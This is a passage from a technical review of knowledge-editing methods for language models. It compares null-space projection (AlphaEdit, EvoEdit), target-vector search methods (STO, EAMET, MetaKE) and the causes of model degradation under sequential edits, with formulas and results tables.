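AlphaEdit computes its projector once, from the unedited model, and protects earlier edits only through a penalty. EvoEdit moves those edits into the projector. After each batch, it takes the part of the batch's keys that the current projector lets through, $PK_t$, and finds the main directions in it. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $Q$, the next projector is

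$$P_{\text{new}}=P-QQ^{T}$$

Later updates can then change the outputs for those keys only through small components that the method ignores. EvoEdit doesn't need the penalty on earlier edits, so each update also takes less computation.

To test how well early edits last, Lyu and colleagues made 2,000 single edits to Llama 3, then rechecked the first 100. Accuracy on those facts had dropped by 53% on the original prompts and 34% on paraphrases with AlphaEdit, compared with 2% and 7% with EvoEdit. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, EvoEdit scored 98.3% on efficacy, 91.2% on generalization and 63.9% on specificity, compared with 66.8%, 58.3% and 51.8% for AlphaEdit.

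BetaEdit does something similar but recomputes its projector only every 1,000 edits, using both the preserved and the edited keys. Without this step, BetaEdit failed on Llama 3 by 5,000 CounterFact edits, even with the restored penalty. Liu and colleagues also added the recomputed projector to MEMIT, PMET and EMMET, and all three then kept working for 10,000 edits.

The starting projector in Llama 3 removes almost nothing, so most of EvoEdit's advantage probably comes from the directions it adds during editing. The evidence that null-space projection protects knowledge is therefore strongest for facts that an editor has written, whose keys are known exactly, and much weaker for what the model learned in pretraining.

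### A protected key is hard to edit

The share formula shows that AlphaEdit writes less of the residual when more of the key lies in protected directions. Suppose that a key's squared length is 9. If none of the key is protected, AlphaEdit writes 90% of the residual. If 90% of the squared length lies in protected directions, $\|Pk\|^2$ is 0.9 and the share drops to 47%. At 99%, the share is 8%. A weaker size penalty would let AlphaEdit write more of the residual, but the update would have to be larger, because it can act on only the small unprotected part of the key. The layer's output for any other key that overlaps with that part would also change more.

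This becomes a practical problem when subjects are closely related. If the cosine between the keys for the iPad and the iPhone is 0.95, fully protecting the iPhone's key removes about 90% of the squared length of the iPad's key. The edit can then use only the small remaining part that distinguishes the two products.

Efficacy fell when Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold, as one would expect if the projection weakens edits whose keys overlap with common directions, but they didn't measure how much of each key was protected. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* also argues that the projection weakens such edits, but its experiments measure how edits carry over between languages and don't test the claim. In English, AlphaEdit succeeded on 97.0% of the CounterFact edits in that study, so the weakening appears small at the usual threshold, which makes sense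 if the projector removes almost nothing.

Protecting earlier edits can make later edits to the same subject much harder. Once EvoEdit has added the iPad's key to the protected directions, $Pk$ is close to zero for every later edit about the iPad. After changing the iPad's maker to Honda, a user could hardly change the maker to Sony or correct the release year. CounterFact rarely repeats a subject, so this problem wouldn't show up in the reported scores.

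Liu and colleagues found a related failure when they moved the edit from the subject's last token to the prompt's last token. The prompt's last token is often a common word such as "is", so many edits had similar keys. After 300 edits to Llama 3, efficacy was 54.7%, compared with 96.8% when editing at the subject's last token. After 2,000 edits at the prompt's last token, efficacy was zero. They also list repeated edits to one subject as a limitation, because those edits have similar keys too.

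The free directions can also run out. Editing 10,000 different subjects could occupy as many as 10,000 of the 14,336 directions in a Llama 3 layer. EvoEdit still wrote nearly all its facts at 10,000 edits, perhaps because the keys overlap and the method ignores their smallest components.

### What a sample of keys can guarantee

With an exact null space, the update protects every key in the space that the sample spans, because an update that changes nothing for two keys changes nothing for any linear combination of them. If every token of a text has a protected key in each edited layer, the model's answer also stays the same, because the first edited layer gives the same outputs as before, the next one receives the same inputs, and so on. But a single unprotected token is enough to remove this guarantee, since attention can carry its changed output to later tokens.

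Collecting more keys doesn't solve the problem. As the sample grows, its keys span more of the space, until every direction is protected and no edit is possible. Some directions have to be left unprotected, and AlphaEdit uses an eigenvalue threshold that selects them by frequency. Common words add to the covariance many times, while a name that appears once adds very little. If no common word's key points in a similar direction, the name's direction can fall below the threshold and be treated as free to edit. AlphaEdit may therefore give the least protection to obscure facts, which are also the least likely to appear in a test of general abilities.

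Fang and colleagues describe the sample as 100,000 fact triples from Wikipedia and cite Meng and colleagues, who collected keys from ordinary text instead. A sample of real facts would fit the purpose better, but it still couldn't protect the other facts about the subject of the edit. For example, the iPad's release year and its maker share a key. If $K_0$ contains that key, AlphaEdit can't write the new maker at all, and if $K_0$ doesn't contain it, the guarantee doesn't cover the release year.

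## Can a better target vector spare other facts?

After an edit that makes Honda the producer of the iPad, a model may also name Honda as the producer of the iPhone 11. This error is called an OverEdit. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit try to prevent it in the Spread stage by penalising or blocking weight changes that would disturb other keys. Several newer methods keep the usual weight update and search for a target vector that does less damage once written into the weights.

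### How a target for one subject reaches another

When the Spread stage writes the iPad's residual $r$ into a matrix that both products share, the iPhone's output moves by a fraction of $r$, according to ROME's side-effect formula. The target determines $r$ but not this fraction, which depends on the two keys and the key covariance. A better target might be shorter, or point in a direction that changes the answer for the iPad but has little effect on the answer for the iPhone.

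Editing one fact is especially likely to affect other facts of the same kind. *Editing memories through few targeted neurons* found that facts with similar relations often depend on many of the same neurons, so changing those neurons for one fact can severely affect the others.

In a batch, the new facts can also damage each other, since each subject picks up a part of every other subject's residual.

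### Adding a neighbour to the search

Baghel and colleagues add one neighbouring fact to the loss. For the iPad edit, let $\tilde p$ be the prompt "The iPhone 11 is produced by" and let $o$ be Apple. The search then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{\delta}\big[o^{*}\mid x_i+p\big]+D_{KL}\big(P_{\delta}[\,\cdot\mid s]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot\mid s]\big)-\log P_{\delta}\big[o\mid\tilde p\big]$$

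The first two terms are the standard loss, which makes "Honda" likely after the iPad prompt and limits drift. The last term is new and grows as "Apple" becomes less likely for the iPhone.

The same $\delta$ therefore has to produce "Honda" when added to the iPad's hidden state and preserve "Apple" when added to the iPhone's. (The published formula uses one symbol for the hidden state in both prompts. Read literally, it would put the iPad's whole hidden state into the iPhone prompt and still require "Apple" there, so it seems more likely to mean adding $\delta$ to the iPhone's own state.) The search is a stricter test than the edited model will face, because the iPhone gets all of $\delta$ during the search but only a fraction of it from the edited weights. The new term makes that fraction less harmful but doesn't reduce it.

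To test this fairly, Baghel and colleagues needed CounterFact records with at least two neighbours that the model already answered correctly, so that they could use one in the search and the rest to measure specificity. That left 739 records for GPT-2 XL, 960 for GPT-J and 1,340 for Llama 2. They ran repeated passes with and without the neighbour until their usual stopping rule applied or they reached ten passes. The table shows accuracy without the neighbour and then with it.

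| Model and method | Passes | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4 → 4 | 99% → 99% | 38% → 36% | 52% → 86% | 54 → 60 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 8 → 9 | 99% → 98% | 31% → 29% | 67% → 85% | 52 → 53 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 2 → 2 | 99% → 99% | 79% → 75% | 63% → 81% | 78 → 84 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 1 → 6 | 99% → 98% | 72% → 69% | 65% → 80% | 76 → 81 |
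| Llama 2, PMET | 3 → 10 | 96% → 62% | 72% → 47% | 70% → 26% | 78 → 40 |

In the two GPT models, specificity rose by 15 to 34 points, while generalization fell by two to four points. A weaker edit would also raise specificity, but it would lower efficacy, which hardly changed, so the search seems to have found a different kind of target. The neighbours in the test were not used in the search, so a target that spares one Apple product tends to spare others. Baghel and colleagues understate this result in their published abstract, where they report that the method reduces OverEdit by up to 6 percentage points, but 6 points is the largest gain in the combined score.

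The protection may be narrow, since the test neighbours share both the relation and the old object with the neighbour used in the search. The results don't show whether the edited model still gives the right maker for a Samsung phone or the right release date for the iPad. The method also needs a suitable neighbour for every edit. CounterFact provides these, but zsRE has only one neighbour per record, so Baghel and colleagues couldn't use that dataset.

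The method failed on Llama 2. It never met the stopping rule, and after ten passes the model's perplexity on ordinary text was 1,414, compared with 31 after three passes without the neighbour. Baghel and colleagues attribute this to the model's general tendency to collapse, which they had also seen with MEMIT. But PMET without the neighbour had run for five passes on Llama 2 without harm, so the new term probably contributed, either directly or by causing more passes.

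They also tried putting random prefixes before the neighbour's prompt, as the search already does for the iPad prompt. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, this raised generalization by one point and lowered specificity by two.

### When two updates add up

Including a neighbour in the loss protects one kind of old fact. In *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (November 2026), Dongyao Chen and colleagues looked for a more general property that would let many edits coexist.

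For a single edit $a$ to one matrix, MEMIT's update is a residual times a row vector:

$$\Delta_a=r_a v_a^{T},\qquad v_a=(C_0+k_ak_a^{T})^{-1}k_a$$

The vector $v_a$ depends on the key and the preserved keys but not on the target. Now take a second edit $b$ and add the two updates. The squared size of the sum is the squared sizes of the two updates plus twice their interaction, which one gets by multiplying the matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. The interaction splits into two factors:

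$$\langle\Delta_a,\Delta_b\rangle_F=\mathrm{tr}\big(v_a r_a^{T} r_b v_b^{T}\big)=(r_a\cdot r_b)\,(v_a\cdot v_b)$$

So if the residuals are perpendicular, the interaction is zero, however similar the keys are. When the interaction is large and positive, the updates reinforce each other and disturb other knowledge more, but when it is large and negative, they partly cancel.

The same algebra applies to the output for any other key. Suppose that each of 100 edits moves the iPhone's output by 0.1. If all the shifts point the same way, the output moves by 10. If they are mutually perpendicular, it moves by only 1, because the squares of their lengths add.

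Edits with perpendicular residuals are "non-interfering" only in a limited sense. Edit $b$ still changes the output for subject $a$ by $r_b\,(v_b\cdot k_a)$, whatever the angle between the residuals. If they are perpendicular, this change doesn't strengthen or weaken the edit to $a$ along the direction of $a$'s residual, but it is still an error. A layer of GPT-J has too few output dimensions for the residuals of 10,000 edits to all be perpendicular to each other.

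### Why penalise length and not overlap?

The obvious next step would be to add $r_a\cdot r_b$ to the loss. But the search handles one fact at a time, and Dongyao Chen and colleagues say that searching for thousands of residuals together would take too much GPU memory. Instead, they make each residual use fewer coordinates, so that two residuals are less likely to use the same ones. Their method, Sparse Target Optimization (STO), adds one term to MEMIT's target loss:

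$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{MEMIT}}+\lambda_1\|r\|_1,\qquad \|r\|_1=\sum_t|r_t|$$

This L1 penalty, also known as the Lasso, favours a few large entries over many small ones. For example, the vectors $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ both have length 1, so a penalty on length is the same for both. Their L1 norms are 1 and 2, so the L1 penalty is smaller for the first.

A probability bound connects sparsity to overlap. If each coordinate $t$ is nonzero in the two residuals with independent probabilities $\pi_{a,t}$ and $\pi_{b,t}$, then

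$$\Pr(r_a\cdot r_b=0)\;\ge\;1-\sum_t\pi_{a,t}\,\pi_{b,t}$$

The bound guarantees little about real targets. GPT-2 XL's hidden state has 1,600 entries. If every residual used 160 of them, chosen at random, the sum would be 16 and the bound would be useless. It guarantees something only when each residual uses fewer than 40 entries. Gradient descent also leaves most entries small but not exactly zero, and two sparse residuals can still concentrate on the same entries. Dongyao Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and treat the bound as a motivation for the method.

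The measurements support the idea better than the bound does. The average size of $r_a\cdot r_b$ fell from 541 to 251 across about 500,000 pairs of residuals, taken from 2,000 facts in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while the loss on the new answers rose only from 0.0152 to 0.0161. The small entries shrank while the largest kept their size.

However, an inner product also falls when vectors get shorter. The average would have fallen by the same amount if every residual had kept its direction and lost 32% of its length. Removing small entries also shortens a vector, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from a change in direction. Comparing the cosines would separate the two effects.

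### Results for sparse targets

In the main tests, Dongyao Chen and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts in a single batch. To measure damage, they checked whether the edit changed the top prediction on unrelated prompts. The table shows accuracy for MEMIT and then for MEMIT with sparse targets.

| Test and model | Efficacy | Generalization | Unrelated predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 2,000 edits, GPT-2 XL | 75.0% → 87.6% | 43.3% → 46.3% | 62.9% → 67.1% |
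| CounterFact, 2,000 edits, GPT-J | 99.4% → 99.5% | 66.9% → 67.8% | 72.6% → 76.6% |
| CounterFact, 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5 | 92.3% → 99.9% | 70.4% → 71.7% | 41.9% → 70.0% |
| zsRE, 2,000 edits, GPT-2 XL | 61.2% → 84.6% | 52.2% → 69.4% | 65.7% → 71.6% |
| zsRE, 2,000 edits, GPT-J | 96.6% → 89.1% | 92.5% → 92.8% | 82.1% → 87.6% |
| zsRE, 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5 | 79.5% → 88.9% | 73.5% → 82.6% | 36.0% → 63.8% |
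| CounterFact, 10,000 edits, GPT-2 XL | 47.6% → 61.4% | 26.6% → 31.9% | 53.4% → 56.8% |
| CounterFact, 10,000 edits, Qwen2.5 | 5.7% → 59.0% | 2.0% → 32.0% | 8.2% → 19.7% |

Sparse targets improved every score except efficacy for GPT-J on zsRE. At 10,000 edits, the improvement on Qwen2.5 was large, but the model was still badly damaged and answered four in five unrelated prompts differently than it had before editing.

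Surprisingly, a penalty on the target can raise efficacy. By itself, the penalty can only make each target fit its new answer slightly less well, and the loss does rise slightly. The gain must therefore arise when the Spread stage writes the targets together, as expected if MEMIT's edits had been interfering with each other.

A stronger penalty isn't always better. On GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, the weakest setting tested ($\lambda_1=0.0003$) raised efficacy to 95.8% and generalization to 60.0%, and kept accuracy on unrelated predictions at 63.0%, about the same as without the penalty. The setting in the table, which is three times as strong, protects unrelated predictions better, but its efficacy is 8 points lower and its generalization 14 points lower than with the weakest setting. Choosing $\lambda_1$ therefore involves the usual tradeoff between writing new facts and preserving old ones.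 Dongyao Chen and colleagues set it by hand for each model, and for GPT-2 XL they used a different value on each dataset.

### EAMET: matching residuals to keys

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, instead want two residuals to be about as similar to each other as their keys are, so that the residuals can coexist.

A matrix returns similar outputs for similar keys, so it can easily give the iPad and the iPhone similar changes, but needs a large update to give them very different ones. Suppose that two keys and two residuals all have length 1. Let $c$ be the cosine between the keys and $\rho$ the cosine between the residuals. The smallest update that writes both residuals exactly, ignoring the preserved keys, has the squared size

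$$\|\Delta\|_F^2=\frac{2-2c\rho}{1-c^2}$$

With $c=0.9$, perpendicular residuals need a weight update with a squared size of 10.5. If the residuals are as similar as the keys ($\rho=0.9$), the squared size is 2, the same as for two edits with perpendicular keys and perpendicular residuals.

This conflicts with the advice behind STO when the keys are close. EAMET then favours similar residuals, while a rule based on perpendicular updates would still push them apart. When the keys are far apart, both methods favour residuals that are far apart. The methods differ because STO's argument adds two updates, each calculated without accounting for the other. A joint update also splits into one term per fact, $r_a u_a^{T}$ and $r_b u_b^{T}$, whose interaction is again $(r_a\cdot r_b)(u_a\cdot u_b)$. But if the matrix has to store both facts exactly, $u_a\cdot u_b$ is negative for similar keys, so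 similar residuals make the update smaller. When preservation is weighted heavily, the joint update is closer to the sum of two separate ones, and STO's argument fits better.

Several facts about one subject are the extreme case because their keys are identical. EAMET therefore pushes their residuals towards a common direction, much as MEMIT-Merge does by searching for one shared target.

EAMET first computes the cosine between every pair of keys. It then searches for the residuals one after another and stores each result. For fact $i$, two terms compare its residual with those already stored. One is the KL divergence between its list of residual cosines and the matching list of key cosines. The other covers the $M$ facts with the most similar keys:

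$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}(i)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(\cos(r_i,r_j)-\cos(k_i,k_j)\big)^2$$

These terms are added to the usual loss for making the new object likely. Facts early in the list have few others to match, while the last ones have to match thousands.

The stored residuals are also small enough to weaken the case for using a sparsity penalty instead of an overlap penalty. Ten thousand residuals for GPT-J contain 41 million numbers, fewer than the 67 million in one of the matrices that MEMIT edits. It is hard to adjust all the residuals together, but a search can avoid overlap between each new residual and those already found.

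### Does misalignment cause failed edits?

Dai and colleagues define a fact's misalignment as the KL divergence between those two lists of cosines, this time over the whole batch. When they used MEMIT to write 200, 500 and 1,000 facts into Llama 2, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 90.0% and then 86.8%, while total misalignment rose from 79 to 243 and then 554. Most of that rise reflects the larger number of facts, since misalignment per fact rose only from 0.40 to 0.55. Misalignment also doesn't explain the difference between models, because the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a slightly higher total at 1,000 facts (562) but an accuracy of 97.8%.

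A comparison within one batch is more persuasive. Dai and colleagues wrote 200 facts into Llama 2 and put 50 tokens of other text before each prompt. The edited model answered 77.4% of the prompts correctly on average, but 90% for the ten facts with the lowest misalignment and 45% for the ten with the highest. These groups are small and may differ in other ways, but the results for DeepSeek were nearly the same, at 91% and 47%.

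Their theorem adds little to this. It bounds the error in a fact's written residual by a sum that grows with misalignment. That sum also includes the term $|\beta_{ii}|\,\|r_i\|$, where $\beta_{ii}$ is the share of its own residual that the fact receives. For a perfect edit $\beta_{ii}$ is 1, so the bound allows an error as large as the whole residual, the same error as writing nothing. The theorem also leaves out the preserved keys. Without them, a matrix can write 1,000 independent keys exactly, whether or not their residuals match.

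EAMET reached about 90% efficacy, measured as accuracy rather than success, when writing 10,000 facts in tests on six models. At that size, it outperformed the other methods tested by an average of 14% on CounterFact and 8% on zsRE. The edits still worked with up to 200 tokens of text before the prompt.

*Capacity Allocation at the Source* reports much weaker results for EAMET. With 2,000 CounterFact edits, EAMET scored below plain MEMIT on GPT-2 XL (71.6% against 75.0% efficacy) and on GPT-J (98.8% against 99.4%). On zsRE, it scored higher than MEMIT on Qwen2.5 (85.2% against 79.5%) but lower on GPT-J (85.3% against 96.6%). With 10,000 edits to Qwen2.5, EAMET scored only 10.2% and MEMIT only 5.7%, so the settings may have been wrong for both. But EAMET's advantage doesn't seem to carry over reliably to other models and settings.

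### MetaKE: searching with the weight update in view

STO and EAMET bias the search toward certain kinds of residuals, but neither checks how the weight update will use them. *MetaKE* (Shuxin Liu, Di Gao and Ou Wu, March 2026) includes the weight update in the search.

Their argument starts from the share of a residual that a single edit writes, $s/(1+s)$, where $s$ depends on the subject's key and the preserved keys. Across the 500 edits they measured, the 95th percentile of $s$ was four to five times the 5th on CounterFact and 49 times the 5th on zsRE. If $s$ ran from 0.5 to 2.5, for example, the written share would run from 33% to 71%. The standard search uses the same KL weight for all these subjects, so it can't adjust for the difference.

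MetaKE starts with a target $v_{\text{init}}$ from the standard search and then refines it over 15 steps:

1. Calculate the weight change that would write the current target, and apply it to a temporary copy of the last edited layer.
2. Run the temporarily edited model and measure the loss.
3. Work out how a change in the target would change that loss, and adjust the target accordingly.

The loss has three parts:

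$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}+\|v-v_{\text{init}}\|^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}$ is low when the edited model gives the new answer, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ is low when its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. The last term keeps the target near its starting point. The temporary weights affect every prompt, so the loss can penalise a target for the iPad that changes answers about other subjects. The standard search affects only prompts that mention the iPad.

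Differentiating through the updates of all the edited layers would take a lot of computation, so MetaKE approximates the gradient. In the last edited layer, AlphaEdit's update for one fact has the form $(v-Wk)M$, where $M$ is a row vector that doesn't depend on the target $v$. The gradient for the target is then the gradient for the weights multiplied by $M^{T}$, plus $2(v-v_{\text{init}})$. This ignores the changes in the lower layers and how they propagate upward. In a test on 100 edits, the approximate gradient pointed in a useful direction 96% of the time, and one step along it reduced the loss 85% as much as a step along the true gradient.

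After the refinement, MetaKE passes the target to AlphaEdit's ordinary update for all the layers. These are the results for 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, given as efficacy, generalization and specificity:

| Model | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit with BLUE | MetaKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2 / 86.2 / 77.2 | 99.9 / 97.6 / 77.1 | 100.0 / 98.0 / 78.8 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 / 96.5 / 76.1 | 99.7 / 97.8 / 76.1 | 99.9 / 98.7 / 76.5 |
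| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 / 94.4 / 66.1 | 99.1 / 92.0 / 69.1 | 99.7 / 94.9 / 72.6 |

MetaKE has the best score in every column, but it clearly spares more old facts only in GPT-2 XL. On Llama 3, its main gain over AlphaEdit is in generalization, and BLUE achieves nearly the same gain by searching for a second target. Fang and colleagues earlier reported different AlphaEdit scores for Llama 3 on the same kind of test (94.2% generalization and 67.9% specificity), so two runs of AlphaEdit can differ by more than AlphaEdit and MetaKE do here.

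To find out where the gain comes from, Shuxin Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested it with zsRE on Llama 3:

| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement (AlphaEdit) | 94.3% | 88.4% | 32.7% |
| Refinement that ignores the protected keys | 95.9% | 90.8% | 32.1% |
| Full MetaKE | 96.8% | 92.5% | 33.1% |

Refining the target without any information about the protected keys produces more than half of the gain in efficacy and generalization. That information seems to matter for specificity, which falls slightly without it and rises slightly with it, though the whole range is only one point.

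### Is the Optimization stage the neglected one?

*Capacity Allocation at the Source* and *MetaKE* both argue that researchers have focused on the weight update and paid too little attention to the target. This is partly a difference in emphasis, since ROME already included a KL term to protect the subject's identity, and PMET changed the search for the target in 2023. In *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) attribute the damage from repeated edits to over-optimized targets and to continued growth of the edited matrices, so both stages contribute.

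All four methods also use a standard weight update that relies on the model's existing keys. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) find that these keys can't be both stable across contexts and specific to one piece of knowledge. A better target can make the overlap between keys less harmful, as the neighbour term does, but can't remove the overlap.

STO allows the most direct comparison of the two stages because Dongyao Chen and colleagues also combined sparse targets with AlphaEdit's update. The table shows efficacy, generalization and how often unrelated predictions stayed unchanged after 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch.

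| Model and weight update | Standard target | Sparse target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 75.0 / 43.3 / 62.9 | 87.6 / 46.3 / 67.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 86.8 / 45.8 / 60.5 | 99.2 / 52.9 / 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5, MEMIT | 92.3 / 70.4 / 41.9 | 99.9 / 71.7 / 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit | 91.6 / 69.8 / 38.2 | 99.7 / 71.8 / 71.1 |

On Qwen2.5, the number of unrelated predictions that an edit changes depends almost entirely on the target vector, and hardly at all on whether the weight update is MEMIT's or AlphaEdit's. On GPT-2 XL, both matter, and the effect of each depends on the other. AlphaEdit's update changes more unrelated predictions than MEMIT's with standard targets, but fewer with sparse targets. Testing with only one kind of target can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong weight update.

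## Why do models degrade when edits are made one after another?

Facts change at different times, so keeping a model up to date requires repeated edits rather than a single batch. Sequential editing does much more damage than batch editing because each search for a target runs on a model that earlier edits have altered, and each weight change adds its side effects to those of the earlier ones.

### Gradual forgetting and sudden collapse

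Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, edited the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with zsRE facts and tested it on eight benchmarks, including general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The unedited model averaged 32.7.

| Edits so far | ROME: benchmark average | ROME: latest edit / all edits so far | MEMIT: benchmark average | MEMIT: latest edit / all edits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
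| 1 | 32.5 | 80% / 80% | 32.8 | 80% / 80% |
| 10 | 32.6 | 93% / 67% | 32.6 | 86% / 87% |
| 20 | 26.8 | 90% / 53% | 20.3 | 88% / 22% |
| 100 | 18.3 | 93% / 52% | 3.1 | 88% / 0% |

After 100 edits, MEMIT had ruined the model but could still insert most new facts, so testing only the latest edit would have missed the damage. Editing in larger batches, editing later layers and using larger models reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

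Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, distinguished two phases of decline. They edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with random sets of CounterFact facts, each about a different subject. With ROME, almost every new edit worked until some point between 100 and 1,000 edits. Before that point, the model slowly forgot earlier edits, gave more wrong answers about neighbouring facts and got worse at four short language tasks. Then a single edit made it forget nearly all the earlier edits and fail the language tasks, and later edits stopped working. With MEMIT, GPT-J reached this point after about 1,400 edits, and until then it forgot about a third as many facts as with ROME.

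When Gupta and colleagues applied ROME's fatal edits to a fresh model, each one broke the model immediately. These "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits. MEMIT's fatal edits did not break a fresh model, so the collapse under MEMIT depended on earlier edits. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) also found single ROME edits that broke GPT-J, which they identified by a jump in perplexity.

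### A fault in ROME's program

Two groups independently traced the disabling edits to ROME's code. The derivation uses one key, $k$, averaged over random prefixes. As Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, showed, the program mixed it with a second key, $k^u$, taken from the prompt without a prefix:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}}=\frac{(v^*-Wk^u)\,k^{T}C^{-1}}{k^{T}C^{-1}k^u}$$

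The code's update is still an exact edit for the bare prompt, since multiplying it by $k^u$ gives $v^*-Wk^u$. But its denominator measures the overlap between two different keys, while the correct denominator, $k^TC^{-1}k$, measures the overlap of a key with itself. If the two keys overlap little, the code's denominator is close to zero and the update is very large.

In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured both parts of the fraction. In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 12.78 for normal facts and 0.04 for facts that broke the model, while the numerator differed by less than a factor of two. These averages imply an update about 500 times as large for the model-breaking facts, close to the 400-fold difference in weight changes.

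Nearly all the disabling facts in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its key in these models looks very different from the keys of later tokens. A prefix moves the subject out of first place, so the averaged key and the bare key no longer match. Llama and Mistral models avoid this because their tokenizers put a start-of-text marker first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, those models collapsed too. (Llama 2 also had 21 disabling facts of another kind, whose subjects ended in a full stop. Their cause is unknown.)

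The percentages reported for GPT-J are consistent with 85 disabling facts in CounterFact, or about one record in 260. If so, a random sequence of edits would reach its first disabling fact after about 260 edits on average, which is consistent with the collapses observed between 100 and 1,000 edits.

### What the correction changed

Using the averaged key throughout stopped the sudden collapses. For the worst disabling edit to GPT-J, perplexity was 49 before editing, 25,909 after editing with the original program, and 52 after editing with the corrected one.

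However, the corrected program mostly failed to write those facts. Efficacy was 31% in GPT-J and 5% in GPT-2 XL, because the edit now targeted the averaged key while the test used a prompt without a prefix. Yang and colleagues raised efficacy to 100% in both models by adding a random prefix to the test prompt. This requires users to add a prefix to their own prompts, and the edit still usually fails when the text begins with the subject.

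The correction helped much more in long sequences. Gupta and colleagues compared the two programs on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J:

| Program and test | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fresh model for each edit | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% | 89.3 |
| Corrected, fresh model for each edit | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% | 92.2 |
| Original, all edits to one model | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% | 57.5 |
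| Corrected, all edits to one model | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% | 80.2 |

The fault may therefore account for part of ROME's poor result in the MEMIT paper, where it scored 50.3 after 10,000 edits.

Models still degraded gradually with corrected edits. On neighbouring facts, the old answer's average lead over the new one fell from 26 percentage points after one edit to 0.16 points after 5,000. The weight changes also kept growing, though smoothly, and performance on other tasks fell.

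### Targets that are too confident

The Optimization stage contributes to this decline by making the model more confident in the new answer than it needs to be. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025; another version of *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*) compares the probabilities of edited facts with those of facts learned in pretraining. Unedited Llama 3 gave the correct object an average probability of 49%. After single edits, the new object had a probability of 99% with EMMET, 77% with MEMIT and 75% with AlphaEdit.

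Raising a probability further generally requires a larger residual, which disturbs the preserved keys more. The damage may be tolerable in one batch, but it accumulates over thousands of updates.

Gupta and colleagues describe locate-and-edit methods as fine-tuning in two steps: gradient descent on a vector, then least squares on a matrix. This suggests a standard remedy for overfitting, which is to stop training early. Their rule stops gradient descent as soon as the new object is the top prediction after every random prefix, whereas ROME usually continues until the object's probability is about 95%. With this rule, the average probability of an edited fact in Llama 3 fell to 61% for EMMET, 41% for MEMIT and 33% for AlphaEdit. Editing was also 61% to 76% faster.

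After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, early stopping raised AlphaEdit's efficacy from 72.7% to 88.4% and its generalization from 63.4% to 82.1%. Weaker edits can work better because they do less damage to previously edited facts.

Overconfidence may not explain all of the decline. Early stopping lowered EMMET's probabilities about as much as MEMIT's, but EMMET preserved general abilities no better. Also, if $\delta$ reaches its maximum length on the first step, as Lut-hub's printout suggests for MEMIT on Llama 2, stopping sooner may change the direction of $\delta$ more than its length. The published measurements don't show whether this happens, because they cover probabilities, not residuals.

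Some overconfidence is also useful, because MEMIT's edited layers produce only part of the target. In GPT-2 XL, early stopping cut the average probability of MEMIT's edited facts from 65% to 14%. With early stopping, generalization after 10,000 edits was lower (73.7% against 79.9%), but specificity was higher (61.7% against 57.9%).

### Weights that keep growing

In the Spread stage, errors accumulate because the usual formula measures each disturbance from the current weights. After $t$ updates, the total change in the outputs for the preserved keys is

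$$(\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_t)K_0$$

but update $t$ penalises only its own part, $\|\Delta_tK_0\|_F^2$. Nothing pulls the outputs back to where they were in the original model. Tiny shifts in the output for a common word can therefore add up to a large one over thousands of updates, especially if they point the same way. AlphaEdit's approximate null space lets such errors through as well.

The weights also grow. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, added up the absolute values of the weights in GPT-2 XL's edited layer. Over a sequence of zsRE edits, the sum rose by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, while ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%. Their remedy keeps only the entries of the target that seem most important for the new fact and retrains those, which makes each weight change smaller. In their tests,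 this preserved over 70% of the models' general abilities.

Gupta and colleagues found that after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, the norm of the edited matrices about doubled with AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold with MEMIT. They then ran 30,000 Wikipedia passages through the models and compared the lengths of the vectors that each module added to the residual stream. Layer 8's MLP supplied 1% of the total length before editing and 7% after AlphaEdit. After MEMIT, it supplied almost 40%, and the five edited layers together supplied 85%.

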